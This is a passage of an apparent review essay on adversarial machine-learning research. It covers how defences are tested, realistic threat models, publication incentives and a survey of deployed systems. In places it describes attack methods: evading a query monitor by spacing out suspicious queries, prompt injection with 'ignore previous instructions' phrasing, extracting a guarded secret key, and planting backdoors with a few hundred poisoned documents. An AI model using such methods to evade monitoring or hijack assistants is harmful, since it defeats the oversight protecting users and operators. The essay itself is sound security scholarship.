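In a later talk, Carlini (2022) noted that symmetric-key cryptography had produced AES, a cipher he called "basically perfect", in less than six years. Researchers had spent longer on defences for image models and were still publishing ones that undergraduates could break. He thought the field had progressed mainly in learning to evaluate defences properly. Some defences come with proofs, but Fenaux and Kerschbaum consider these defences impractical because they need several orders of magnitude more computation for each answer.

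Models are harder to secure than ciphers. A cipher's designer can completely scramble the relation between input and output, but a model is useful only if it usually gives similar pictures similar labels. That regularity also lets an attacker learn from queries.

Cryptographers also limit the attacker they assume. In *Gaming security by obscurity*, Pavlovic (2011) points out that Shannon allowed his attacker unlimited computing power, and that modern cryptography began when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman dropped this assumption. Cryptographers still assume that if a practical method of breaking a system exists, the attacker will find it. Pavlovic questions this assumption and asks whether a system could gain security by studying its attackers and adapting to them. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) explores a limit like Diffie and Hellman's for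 machine learning, allowing adversarial examples to exist as long as no attacker with realistic computing power can find them.

Kerckhoffs's principle assumes that the attacker does not have the key. A white-box attacker has everything, including the model's parameters, and no cipher would be secure against an attacker with that much access. The principle therefore clearly rules out a defence that fails once the attacker learns that it uses a rounding step. Whether evaluators should also give the attacker the parameters depends on how likely the parameters are to leak and how closely an attacker could imitate them, both of which vary by product.

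### What a test of an isolated model leaves out

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* that the lessons of 2018 have become a standard that real defences cannot meet and do not need to. They say reviewers expect a defence to protect a model that has no other safeguards around it, against an attacker with unlimited access, and to withstand future attacks as well. Protections outside the model therefore get no credit. An open-source toolkit from IBM, where two of the paper's four authors work, has 31 defences against evasion, all of which either filter the model's inputs or change the model itself.

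Eykholt and colleagues think reviewers are much more lenient with attacks. Their example is a 2023 paper in which a doctor or nurse hides improper access to patient records from a model that detects suspicious requests. The attacker has full access to that model, although hospital staff would normally have none. The attacker also needs to know which records colleagues have opened. The hospital's log contained about 82,500 requests a week, so even 30% of it would be some 24,700 requests. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would observe 140. Someone in the IT department might have the necessary access, but could probably bypass the detector.

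Eykholt and colleagues also tested a defence that white-box tests ignore. Most attacks submit many nearly identical images, so a company could watch for them, much as a website locks an account after several wrong passwords. The researchers attacked a small image classifier 100 times with each of two methods, one using the model's gradients and one using only its outputs. Without monitoring, both methods succeeded every time. They then added a monitor that compared each new image with the previous 50, and counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the model before triggering an alarm.

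| Attack | Successes against an ordinary model | Successes against an adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Uses gradients | 41 of 100 | 7 of 100 |
| Uses only outputs | 24 of 100 | 13 of 100 |

The monitor raised no false alarms on more than 130,000 ordinary images and voice commands. It worked better with the hardened model because attackers needed more attempts, which gave the monitor more chances to detect them. Making models robust and monitoring for attackers can therefore complement each other.

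The attacker can adapt here too. When Eykholt and colleagues inserted 35 harmless images between suspicious rounds, the two attacks succeeded 25 and 23 times against the hardened model. With longer gaps, they almost always succeeded. Eykholt and colleagues answer that the extra queries take time and money, and that an attacker who misjudges the monitor's memory will set off an alarm. They concede that an attacker could train a substitute model on ordinary-looking queries and prepare the attack offline.

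Apruzzese and colleagues defend this kind of work by arguing that attackers with limited knowledge are the more likely threat. A 2020 malware-detection contest suggests both its value and its limits. The winning detector included a layer to catch attackers who probed it with repeated queries, and it stopped 77% of the malware that contestants submitted. But one team got all 50 of its samples past every detector in the contest by hiding the malware inside other programs.

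### Sound defences and likely threats

Supporters of worst-case testing can accept much of this. Carlini and colleagues expect a spam detector whose attackers cannot access the model to need a very different evaluation from a self-driving car's vision system, and they say that anyone attacking a defence must respect the limits its designers stated. Athalye and colleagues title one of their recommendations "Define a (realistic) threat model", and they want the attacker, at a minimum, to know the architecture and training algorithm and to be able to submit queries. A query monitor can pass such a test if it still works when the attacker knows it exists. The length of its memory would even make a tolerable secret key, since a company can change it quickly, though an attacker with enough disposable accounts might discover it.

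The sharpest remaining disagreement is about whether to limit the attacker's computation. Athalye and colleagues consider such a limit meaningless, because a defence that makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one has not made the model more robust. Eykholt and colleagues reply that delay gives a company time to respond. Who is right depends on where the attacker does the work. The company has a record of every query to its service, but it cannot see calculations on the attacker's own computer. Eykholt and colleagues themselves cite a server error at the face-recognition company Clearview AI that exposed source code and credentials that an outsider could have used to download its models. After such a leak, the company would have nothing to monitor until the finished attack arrived.

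Much of the rest of the dispute comes from confusing whether a defence is sound with whether a threat is likely. A defence is sound if it does what its designers claim under the conditions they state. A strong adaptive attack is the right way to test this, whether or not any criminal would carry it out. Thermometer encoding failed this test, and a survey of criminals would not change that result. The likelihood of a threat depends on whether anyone with a motive has the access and resources that the attack requires. As the hospital example shows, breaking a model in a laboratory cannot establish this.

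Reviewers make a mistake when they reject a query monitor because someone with the model's parameters could get around it, if its designers never claimed to stop such an attacker. Eykholt and colleagues also object to reviewers who reject defences on suspicion alone, and quote one who called a method "merely a clever version of gradient masking". But defences failed in all thirteen re-tests, so reviewers have good reason to be suspicious. Companies make the opposite mistake if they take the absence of known attacks as proof that a defence works.

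A paper can address both questions by testing several kinds of attacker. Apruzzese and colleagues praise the evaluation of FlowLens, a system that identifies websites from patterns in network traffic. Its designers first tested attackers who did not know it existed, all of whom failed, and then gradually gave the attackers more knowledge and power.

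## The case for simplified problems as science

Both camps so far treat adversarial machine learning as a branch of security. A third view is that a problem can be worth solving even if no attacker will ever pose it, as long as researchers present it as science and not as protection. In *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (2019), the machine-learning researcher Catherine Olsson wrote that experts usually know the difference between the two, but that people in the media and in policy often miss it. A commenter on her post was less sure about the experts, and observed that many papers on imperceptible changes give no research motivation, perhaps because researchers think they need a real-world threat to get published.

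In one standard demonstration, a tiny change to a photograph of a cat makes a classifier label it guacamole. Nobody gains anything by causing this error. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini said the demonstration was "not a real threat" but pointed to something fundamental, because models are just as easy to break in settings that matter.

Early advocates sometimes justified security work as a good research problem, for reasons that do not depend on whether anyone would carry out the attacks. *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (OpenAI, 2017) called adversarial examples "a good aspect of security to work on" because the problem was concrete, researchers could address it soon, and it was hard enough to need serious effort.

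### Two reasons to write a paper

Rando and colleagues accept at least two reasons for research in the field: studying real-world vulnerabilities and advancing scientific understanding. They say each paper should state which reason it serves, and readers should judge it accordingly.

A paper about a real vulnerability may study an ill-defined problem if the potential harm is clear and immediate. For example, it is useful to know that people can manipulate a language model into giving harmful answers, even if nobody can define "harmful" precisely. For a paper that aims at understanding, Rando and colleagues recommend a formal problem on which others can measure progress. They add that researchers who cannot solve carefully limited problems have little hope of solving vaguer ones.

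The rule would settle some of the earlier disputes. The digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues designed withstood every attack within its bound but failed when someone drew a line across the image. That failure would disqualify it as protection for a product, but its resistance within the bound is still a scientific success, and the failure raises a new question.

Carlini and colleagues argue that even research with no security motive needs a precise threat model, because otherwise a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivial to refute. They also describe a motive unrelated to attackers, which is to measure how far machines are from human abilities. A classifier that beats people on ordinary photographs may do no better than random guessing after small changes to those photographs, which suggests that it makes decisions in a fundamentally different way than people do.

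Such research has also taught the field about ordinary errors. Image classifiers make mistakes on pictures with random noise, which no attacker designed. Gilmer et al. (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, gave theoretical and experimental evidence that these mistakes and adversarial examples have the same cause. If so, a defence that works should also reduce errors on noisy images, which an evaluator can measure without searching for an attack.

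### Membership inference and prompt injection

Rando and colleagues wrote their paper because they think the field is running out of well-defined problems. They argue that the problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate since researchers turned to language models.

Membership inference used to have an exact meaning because an image classifier learned from a fixed set of separate pictures, and any given picture was either in the set or not. To test an attack, researchers could retrain the model without a particular picture and compare the two models' outputs on it.

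A language model learns from text across much of the internet, where the same content recurs in many forms. It may know much of the plot of *Harry Potter* from reviews and Wikipedia pages, so this knowledge doesn't prove that the book was in the training data. Companies also rarely publish that data, so researchers lack a reliable set of non-members (documents the model wasn't trained on) for comparison. Some researchers collect non-members afterwards, but these often differ from the training data in other ways. If the non-members are newer articles, for instance, an attack can score well just by detecting references to recent events. Retraining the model without one document would allow a better comparison, but a single training run can cost millions of dollars.

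With prompt injection, the attacker's goal is often clear, such as making an assistant send an email, and an evaluator can check whether the email was sent. However, the attacker may mislead the assistant over several steps, and researchers often cannot see what happens between those steps, so it is hard to improve an attack systematically. Most attacks therefore use handwritten prompts, such as telling the model to ignore its previous instructions, and defenders train their models mainly against attacks they already know.

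A proper test also needs an assistant with working tools. Many researchers simulate the tools and let another language model judge the outcome. Some test environments measure success exactly, but adding new tasks to them takes a lot of work. Companies also update their products without announcing it, so two teams that report different results may have attacked different systems.

An attacker who plants text on a web page is far more plausible than one who must keep every pixel within 8 levels of its original value, but the pixel problem makes results much easier to compare. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) could provide a shared benchmark for the pixel problem because a fixed set of automated attacks can test every defence under the same bound. Rando and colleagues consider it inherently difficult to create a similar standard simplified problem for prompt injection.

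### When resistance to small changes is necessary

Supporters of the bounded-perturbation problem have often claimed that it has more than scientific value. Carlini and colleagues concede that it is "highly limited" and that a model can resist small changes and still fail against a realistic attacker. But they think a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. If so, resistance to small changes is necessary for security.

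The argument depends on the unstated assumption that the real attacker can make every change within the bound. This is true of some real attackers, but the conclusion does not follow for those who can make only some of the changes.

| Attacker | Can they make every small change? | An easier method |
|---|---|---|
| Ad network facing a visual ad-blocker | Nearly, within the parts of the page it controls | Disguising the page's code, if the blocker relies on it |
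| Pirate streaming a boxing match | Yes | Cropping the picture |
| Malware author | No, because the program must still run | Hiding the malware inside another program |
| Vandal at a stop sign | No, because a camera takes the picture | Putting a bag over the sign |

An ad network trying to evade an ad-blocker best fits the threat model of small, hidden changes. *AdVersarial* (Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues, 2018) studies ad-blockers that recognise advertisements by their appearance. The blocker runs in the user's browser, so anyone can download it and examine the model. An ad network has to show a particular client's advertisement, so it cannot keep trying new ones until one gets through, and it wants users not to notice any change. Tramèr and colleagues therefore call the threat model "entirely appropriate" here, replying directly to critics who had found no compelling example.

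The researchers attacked seven ad detectors and fooled each one every time. Two of the detectors were the researchers' own imitations of a project by Adblock Plus, which makes a popular ad blocker. For detectors that look at a screenshot of the whole page, the researchers found a single change that worked on nearly all combinations of websites and advertisements. A malicious Facebook user could also upload an altered picture that made a blocker hide someone else's post.

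Even in this case, the threat depends on the product's design. Facebook was already evading one popular blocker without adversarial examples, by scrambling the page code behind the word "Sponsored". Publishers would need small visual changes only once blockers stopped relying on page code.

The pirate example helps supporters less. A copyright filter that fails against small changes is insecure, but making it resist them achieves little while cropping still works. An attacker may also be unable to find a change that would work, even if they could make it. The phisher, for example, gets too few verdicts to search for one.

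Making a model too resistant to small changes can also be harmful. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for small changes that alter what a picture shows. By changing 20 pixels, they turned a handwritten 3 into a 5, and models trained to ignore small changes still read it as a 3. They then tested a model that was mathematically guaranteed, for 87% of test images, to keep giving the original image's correct label as long as no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. On images that a program had altered within this limit, the model agreed with people only 60% of the time. On images altered by hand, it agreed 12% of the time, about the same as guessing among ten digits. Agreement was low because the model kept giving the original label even though many of the pictures no longer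 showed the original digit.

A better measure of similarity would avoid this, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is as hard as the classification task, because anyone who had it could label any picture by finding the most similar labelled one. Their experiments used handwritten digits because no other image task had models with strong resistance to adversarial changes. The usual bound for photographs is 8/255, or about 0.03, far smaller than the 0.4 in this test, so the harm may not appear there until researchers can build models that resist larger changes.

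### Overfitting to the simplified problem

Goodfellow and his co-authors originally intended bounded perturbations as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, and they hoped its solution would carry over to other problems. But if researchers compete on the toy problem for years, they may get better only at that problem.

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) measured this on photographs in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. They trained models against bounded perturbations of increasing size and tested them against six other attacks, including artificial snow, artificial fog and image warping. A score of 100 means that a model does as well against an attack as models trained against that attack.

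| Largest pixel change in training | Accuracy on unaltered images (%) | Score against bounded perturbations | Average score against the six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training with changes of up to 4 levels tripled the score against the other attacks. Raising the limit to 16 improved the score on the standard problem but reduced the score against the other attacks. Even the model trained with the largest changes beat the undefended one, so training on the toy problem did give some protection against other attacks. Criminals are not known to use snow or fog as attacks either, so the experiment shows how narrow the benefit is but does not measure protection against real attackers.

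A benchmark's organisers can prevent a different kind of overfitting, in which a defence beats the benchmark's attacks but not better ones. Croce and colleagues invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks for this reason. This keeps scores on the bounded problem reliable, but it does not make that problem more like other problems. Even some critics of the bounded problem want to keep it for comparison. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns that training for norm-bounded robustness can make models more vulnerable to other attacks, but still calls it "a useful benchmark task".

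### Simpler problems for language models

In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue that research on language models needs its own simplified problems. They partly blame badly chosen research objectives for the earlier run of broken defences. A researcher could ask whether a model's answer contains a slur or reveals a hidden key, instead of whether it is harmful. A program can check for the slur or the key by searching the text.

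Schwinn and colleagues admit that such goals may widen the gap between research and real threats. A model that never reveals the key might still help someone plan a cyberattack. But the gap may be wider for some simplified problems than for others. Real attackers want to extract confidential information, so the hidden key is closer to a plausible threat than the slur.

Rando and colleagues describe the opposing view in their own paper. According to this view, the problems look messier because researchers have finally moved beyond toy problems. Researchers could have limited jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, to a fixed number of words or to small edits of a sentence. Most chose to study attackers without such limits, which made the problems messier. Some also see progress because newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that newer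 models may resist typical attacks better, but think that resistance to the best attacks has barely improved.

The opposing view is more convincing for attacks than for defences. If an attacker gets an assistant to send one email that its user did not want, the attacker has proved a vulnerability, even if the wider problem is poorly defined. But a defender's claim that no attack works means little until someone has specified which attacks count.

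### Real systems as a source of research problems

In *Adversarial attacks that matter*, a 2021 talk at a workshop of the computer-vision conference ICCV, Carlini suggested a way to serve both purposes. He rated attacks by whether they offered new ideas, targeted a real system and had a realistic threat model. Each of his earlier examples failed at least one of these criteria, but the attacks on ad-blockers met all three. He urged his audience to attack and defend real systems.

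Carlini's reasons were largely scientific. An attacker trying to evade a website's content filter can make few queries and does not know the model's design or how the site preprocesses images. One trying to evade a malware detector can make almost no queries and does not know which features it uses, while bounds on the size of a change "don't matter". Each of these obstacles is a research problem that the standard rules leave out. Carlini said he did not care whether a defence was robust, only that researchers learned something new from it.

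Researchers who follow this advice face the difficulties that Rando and colleagues describe, since companies change their products and reveal little about them. The ad-blocker study largely avoided these difficulties. Researchers could examine the blockers directly because they run on the user's own computer, and Tramèr and colleagues published their data and classifiers so that others could repeat the tests.

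## What gets published, and why

The ad-blocker study is unusual because it tested real products. It was published in 2019 and is one of 88 papers from the four leading security conferences that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed. Only about a fifth of the 88 tested a real ML system. Nobody can tell from a count of published papers why researchers chose their topics or why reviewers accepted the results, so the count alone can't confirm the view, common among critics, that peer review is to blame.

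### Four security conferences

The four conferences published 1,549 papers from 2019 to 2021. Apruzzese and colleagues searched these for work on machine learning, examined 131 candidates and kept the 88 that dealt with attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Two of the reviewers independently answered twelve questions about each paper, then compared their answers.

| Characteristic | Share of the 88 papers (%) |
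|---|---|
| Focuses on attacks, not defences | 72 |
| Studies evasion | 52 |
| Considers only deep learning (neural networks) | 89 |
| Tests on images | 63 |
| Tests on malware, phishing or network intrusion | 5 |
| Tests a real ML system | 20 |
| Never mentions economics | 27 |
| Releases its code | 51 |

Some of these figures are weak evidence about realism. Testing on images can be realistic, since the commercial phishing detector described earlier consists of image classifiers. The 5% figure for malware, phishing and intrusion is stronger evidence, because companies face attackers in those areas every day. The focus on neural networks matters because some security products use other methods, such as decision trees, which have no gradients for an attacker to follow.

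Apruzzese and colleagues defined real systems generously, including papers that attacked a very popular public model, such as the object detector YOLO, even if no company's product was involved. None of the 88 papers attacked an invisible system like Facebook's spam defences.

Published work also changed quickly. Images appeared in more than 75% of the papers in 2019 but about half in 2021. The share of papers that released code rose from 25% to 65%, and the share that measured some kind of cost rose from under 30% to over 60%. But these costs rarely included human time and expertise, and the share of papers that tested a model on its own stayed near 80%.

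The review has no figure for one of the critics' main complaints, that attackers in papers have too much access. Apruzzese and colleagues recorded what the weakest attacker in each paper knew, but decided the scenarios differed too much to be counted together. Even the labels were inconsistent, so that one paper's "gray-box" attacker knew the same things as another's "white-box" attacker. The review also leaves out machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICLR, and ends before language models came to dominate the field.

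In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) examined 72 newer papers on language models, published in 2023 and 2024 at the same four conferences and at four software-engineering conferences. Just over half concern the security or safety of the models themselves, while the rest use the models for tasks such as finding software flaws. Evertz and colleagues looked for nine methodological pitfalls and found at least one in every paper. The papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls they contained.

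Evertz and colleagues did not count attacker access either, but two of their pitfalls concern differences between the model researchers tested and the one people use. In 34 of the 72 papers, researchers applied their findings to models they had not tested, often larger ones. In 53, they did not identify the exact version of the model. To see how much versions matter, Evertz and colleagues told models to protect a secret key and attacked each version 1,000 times. The attacks extracted the key from one version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo 4.6% of the time and from another 16.1%. A paper that gave only the model's name could therefore be describing a version more than three times as vulnerable as the one its readers used.

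### Tabular data and stolen models

*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 papers that introduced attacks on models for tabular data, which is data in rows and columns, such as loan applications or network traffic records. It checks whether each paper addressed eight practical considerations.

| Consideration | What it asks | Papers that addressed it (of 53) |
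|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Does the attack cause errors? | 53 |
| Feasibility | Does the altered record obey the rules of the data? | 44 |
| Dataset suitability | Does the data suit the threat? | 30 |
| Defence awareness | Does the attack work on a defended model? | 19 |
| Efficiency | How much time or how many queries does it need? | 18 |
| Transferability | Does it also fool other models? | 15 |
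| Plausibility | Would the record look normal to an expert? | 11 |
| Semantic preservation | Does the correct answer stay the same? | 6 |

Dyrmishi and colleagues suspect that a new attack needs a competitive success rate to get published, and that researchers neglect other considerations as a result. The way they chose papers weakens the evidence for this. They included only papers that introduced a new attack, and almost anyone who presents an attack will report whether it works. Five of the 53 papers were preprints, which researchers post without peer review. These reported efficacy too, though the researchers may have been writing with future reviewers in mind.

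Not all the low numbers are signs of neglect, because some researchers reject plausibility as a requirement, as Kireev and colleagues did in their bank-fraud example. The complaint about access also fits this literature poorly, since 32 of the 61 attacks in the 53 papers were black-box, 23 were white-box and 6 were in between. The critics' economic argument fits better, since only one paper measured success by how much money a bank would lose.

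Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute the high score for feasibility partly to explicit requirements at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy and at USENIX Security. If they are right, peer review has made these attacks more realistic. But researchers who work with tabular data have to consider feasibility anyway, because a program can easily reject a loan application that lists a negative age.

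Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) found much less agreement on what to test in research on model stealing. Their review, *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, covers 47 papers on copying image classifiers. Only a small fraction explicitly defined a threat model, and some that did never tested it, so Oliynyk and colleagues inferred most of the threat models from the experiments. They sorted them by what the attacker knew about the target's training data and design, and by what kind of output the attacker saw. None of the 24 resulting combinations had more than 11 papers, and a quarter had none, so few of the published results are directly comparable.

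Many of these attackers know very little, which seems realistic, but they compensate by sending many queries. An attacker without any real images typically needs millions of queries, or at least 100 for every image in the target's training set. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures with 50,000 training images, that would be 5 million queries, which would take 58 days at one per second. Oliynyk and colleagues think the most practical attacker may be one with pictures similar to the training data but from a different source. Researchers have studied this attacker less than those with the original data, unrelated pictures or no pictures.

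### Flawed tests and missing code

Some security papers have the opposite problem and consider no attacker at all. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) examined 30 papers that use machine learning for tasks such as detecting malware. They looked for ten pitfalls and found at least three in every paper. More than half of the papers had an "inappropriate threat model", meaning that the researchers failed to consider attacks on their own model, so this figure is not evidence that papers assume attackers who are too strong. Arp and colleagues recommend testing against attackers who adapt and, where possible, have full knowledge.

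More than half of the papers also relied on laboratory tests without discussing their practical limits. When Arp and colleagues surveyed 135 of the papers' authors, 49 replied, and 92% agreed that this was common in security research. They thought poor measures of performance were easier to avoid. This suggests researchers know about the gap between laboratory and product but find it hard to close, although the replies covered only 13 of the 30 papers.

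Other researchers can test an attack under more realistic conditions only if they can run it. *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2023) studied machine-learning papers from the four security conferences. According to *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026), the study covered 744 papers from 2013 to 2022 and took more than eight person-years. It found that only 298 of the papers came with artifacts, meaning code or other materials. Fewer than half of the artifacts ran, and only 20% of the codebases tested reproduced the published results.

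Conferences have tried to improve matters by having volunteer committees check artifacts. According to *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026), Olszewski and colleagues found that these committees made no statistically significant difference. At most conferences, the check is optional and happens after acceptance, so it cannot affect the decision to publish.

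Apruzzese and colleagues suspect that some researchers withhold code because they fear criticism. They cite DeepSec, a platform for testing attacks and defences, whose public code helped others find flaws in its evaluation. They also accept that privacy or an employer's rules can prevent release. *The Reproducibility Revolution* (2025), from FICS, a cybersecurity institute at the University of Florida, notes that even with the code, exact reproduction can be impossible in fields where conditions change over time.

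### Novelty and success

None of these reviews observed peer reviewers making decisions, so the explanations for what gets published are conjectures, though some fit the evidence better than others.

Apruzzese and colleagues say that attack papers outnumber defence papers because people usually consider attacks more novel. An attack can introduce a new threat model or kind of target, so that there is no earlier result to beat. This would reward researchers for slightly changing an assumption and claiming a new setting. The scattered literature on model stealing fits this explanation, as does the complaint by Dyrmishi and colleagues that researchers often present similar attacks as new.

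However, attacks would probably outnumber defences even without such a reward, because showing that an attack works is easier than showing that a defence does. The first attack in a new setting can also teach researchers something, whatever the reason for choosing it.

Demand for high success rates could make published papers less realistic even if no reviewer cared about the threat model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers start 100 projects attacking benchmark models and 100 attacking live products. They succeed against 80 of the benchmark models and 20 of the products, and conferences publish only the successes. Only 20% of the published papers would then be about live products, although half the projects were. Readers would also not learn about the 80 products that withstood attack, so they would think products are weaker than they are.

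But the same 20% could arise even if reviewers accepted everything. If a project on a live product took four times as long as one on a benchmark, and researchers divided their time equally between the two kinds, they would finish four benchmark projects for every live one. The 20% in the review of the four conferences is compatible with reviewers' choices, the difference in project length, or both.

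Researchers get little credit for attacks that fail. Someone who spends six months on a well-protected product and cannot break it may have nothing to submit, and will probably choose an easier target next time. Oliynyk and colleagues want conference organizers to encourage papers on negative results, which would also save others from repeating the work.

Reviewers have a sound reason to hesitate over failed attacks, though. A failed attack may mean that the target is strong or that the attack was poor, and the history of broken defences suggests that poor attacks are common. A failure against a live product is even harder to interpret, because an outsider usually can't tell which layer stopped the attack. A failure is more informative if the same paper also tests stronger attackers and shows when they begin to succeed, as FlowLens does.

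### Benchmarks and security language

Public benchmarks make results easy to compare. A researcher who uses CIFAR-10 can set a new success rate beside dozens of old ones, and a reviewer can see which is higher. Every paper that does this gives the next researcher another reason to use CIFAR-10. Of the 47 papers on model stealing, 45 used CIFAR-10 or one of two sets of small greyscale images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). Oliynyk and colleagues urge researchers to use more difficult datasets, but also to reuse those from earlier attacks so that others can compare the results.

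Reviewers may add to the pressure. According to Dyrmishi and colleagues, reviewers often encourage researchers to use several datasets to show that a method works generally. An easy way to comply is to add a familiar dataset, even if it has nothing to do with attackers. Some papers on tabular attacks use measurements of iris flowers from 1936, although an attacker would gain nothing by making a model misclassify an iris. Dyrmishi and colleagues themselves suspect a more innocent cause, the lack of a standard benchmark for tabular attacks.

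Convenient data can also distort results. Arp and colleagues point out that researchers who collect Android apps without checking their sources will probably get most of their harmless apps from Google's store and most of their malware from Chinese app markets. They trained the malware detector DREBIN on such a mixture, and it found 96.4% of the malware. When both kinds of app came from Google's store, it found only 84.6%. One of the five strongest signs of a harmless app in the original mixture was the web address of Google's store, so the detector had partly learned to recognise where apps came from. An attacker who fooled it by adding that address would be exploiting a quirk of the dataset, and the same attack might not work on a commercial detector.

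Still, researchers would need shared benchmarks even if reviewers did not ask for them, as the scattered results on model stealing show.

Security language could also help a paper by making a small improvement on a benchmark seem more urgent, for example if the introduction mentions a car crash or a bank fraud. Writing that introduction takes an hour, whereas testing the threat could take months. The papers on image defences that Gilmer and colleagues criticised may be examples. The model-stealing papers that define one threat model and test another also fit this explanation, because the stated threat had no effect on their experiments. However, nobody has shown that such claims persuaded reviewers.

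Researchers may also use this language without trying to impress anyone. "Attack" and "adversarial" are ordinary technical terms in the field and may refer to any deliberate change that causes an error. They mean something different to people who protect real systems. Some practitioners replied, "Are there attacks that are not adversarial?" when Apruzzese and colleagues asked whether they tested against adversarial attacks.

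### Barriers to testing products

Many researchers may study their own models because they cannot study anyone else's. Oliynyk and colleagues explain that the law protects models as trade secrets and that copying one, even for science, could destroy its owner's intellectual property. A company may also limit queries to its model. Researchers cannot measure how well their copy performs the original task if they do not know exactly what it was. Oliynyk and colleagues still recommend testing real services, alongside a stable laboratory model that others can use for comparison.

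Apruzzese and colleagues likewise suspect that tests on real systems are scarce because permission is hard to get. Invisible systems are the hardest to study, since companies usually protect them with confidentiality agreements. Money seems to be a smaller obstacle. Two papers in the review estimated that their queries to commercial services would cost only a few dollars, and another fooled object detectors with light from projectors, some of which cost a few hundred dollars.

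If a company refuses permission for a study of its product, the researcher has no paper to submit, and the study ends before reviewers are involved. Reviewers can also discourage such studies by insisting on results that others can repeat exactly. Researchers can share a benchmark and a trained model, but a company may update its product the week after it is tested. A reasonable demand for reproducibility may therefore favour less realistic tests.

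### Evidence that would implicate reviewers

To show that reviewers cause the pattern, researchers would have to look at rejected papers. If reviewers penalise realistic attackers, papers with such attackers should be accepted less often than papers of similar quality with stronger attackers. Researchers could make this comparison at ICLR, which publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers. The comparison would miss papers that researchers never submitted because they expected rejection.

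Researchers could also use the text of the reviews to count how often reviewers ask for a higher success rate, another benchmark or a more powerful attacker, and to check whether they give lower scores when these are missing. So far the debate has relied on individual complaints, such as the reviews that Eykholt and colleagues quoted. These show that some reviewers reason this way, but not how many, and the people who quote them are usually defending a rejected paper.

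An experiment would give stronger evidence. The organisers could write four versions of a paper that differ only in the target (a benchmark or a live product) and the success rate (40% or 90%), and send each version to randomly chosen reviewers. Using all four combinations would separate the effect of the target from the effect of the success rate. The reviewers would have to agree in advance to take part in a study without knowing which papers were artificial.

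Changes in conference rules offer another test. If the requirements at the two security conferences made tabular attacks more feasible, the attacks published there should have become more feasible after the rules took effect, and by more than those published elsewhere. Researchers would have to allow for authors who moved their work to a conference with different rules.

Surveying researchers about which attacks on real products they considered but abandoned, and why, could show how much reviewers affect what gets published. If most stopped because a company refused permission, new reviewing rules would change little. The critics would have a much stronger case if most had working attacks but expected reviewers to dismiss the success rate as too low.

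## Do deployed systems give attackers the access papers assume?

Literature reviews can show how much access researchers assume attackers have, but not how much real products give them, so Grosse and colleagues surveyed people who build AI products and presented the results at USENIX Security in 2024. Their anonymous questionnaire had 43 questions. They recruited participants from April to July 2023 through personal contacts, Twitter, LinkedIn and Slack groups for AI practitioners, and did not pay them. Anyone working with AI could take part, unless they said they worked only with products such as ChatGPT. Of the 271 people who responded, 201 answered every question, and just over half had models in production.

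### What practitioners reported

Participants said what a third party could reach, meaning anyone at all and not just the company's employees and clients.

| Part of the system | Open to third parties (%) | Not accessible (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 6.6 | 71.6 |
| The model itself | 7.7 | 75.5 |
| Inputs | 39.5 | 48.1 |
| Outputs | 49.1 | 37.0 |

Most attacks need more than one kind of access. About a third of participants let outsiders only submit inputs and see outputs, and a quarter gave no access. Only 4.1%, or about 11 people, gave outsiders the access a white-box evasion attack needs, whereas 34.6% gave enough for evasion without access to the model. Model stealing was possible in 35.3% of cases and membership inference in 37.3%. Backdoors and attribute inference were each possible in fewer than 5%. Grosse and colleagues concluded, in part, that all six attacks are possible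 in some cases.

The low figure for training data leaves out indirect access. Among participants who kept their training data closed, at least 42% had taken some of it from public sources, where an attacker might tamper with it before the company collects it. Almost half of all participants also fine-tuned third-party models, which means they trained them further on their own data. An attacker who put a backdoor in the original model could then reach these participants without any access to their data.

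The other half of the conclusion is that papers often assume the attacker has too much access. In 13 of 16 poisoning papers that Grosse and colleagues took from an earlier review, the attacker alters 10% to 30% of the training data, and in the other three, more than 30%. Among the practitioners, 30.3% used no public data and 20.4% took less than a tenth of their data from public sources. Up to 30.3% took more than 30% of their data from public sources, but an attacker would rarely control all the public data a company collects. A percentage may also be the wrong measure, since 250 documents were enough to create a backdoor in the language models that Souly and colleagues trained.

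Grosse and colleagues made the same comparison for query budgets, again using earlier reviews of the literature.

| Number of queries | Black-box evasion papers that need this many (of 11) | Model-stealing papers that need this many (of 40) | Practitioners who allow this many (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 36.5 |
| Fewer than 100 | 2 | 5 | 15.5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 9 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 16 | 7.4 |
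| More than 100,000 | – | 10 | 1.1 |
| Unlimited | – | – | 15.6 |

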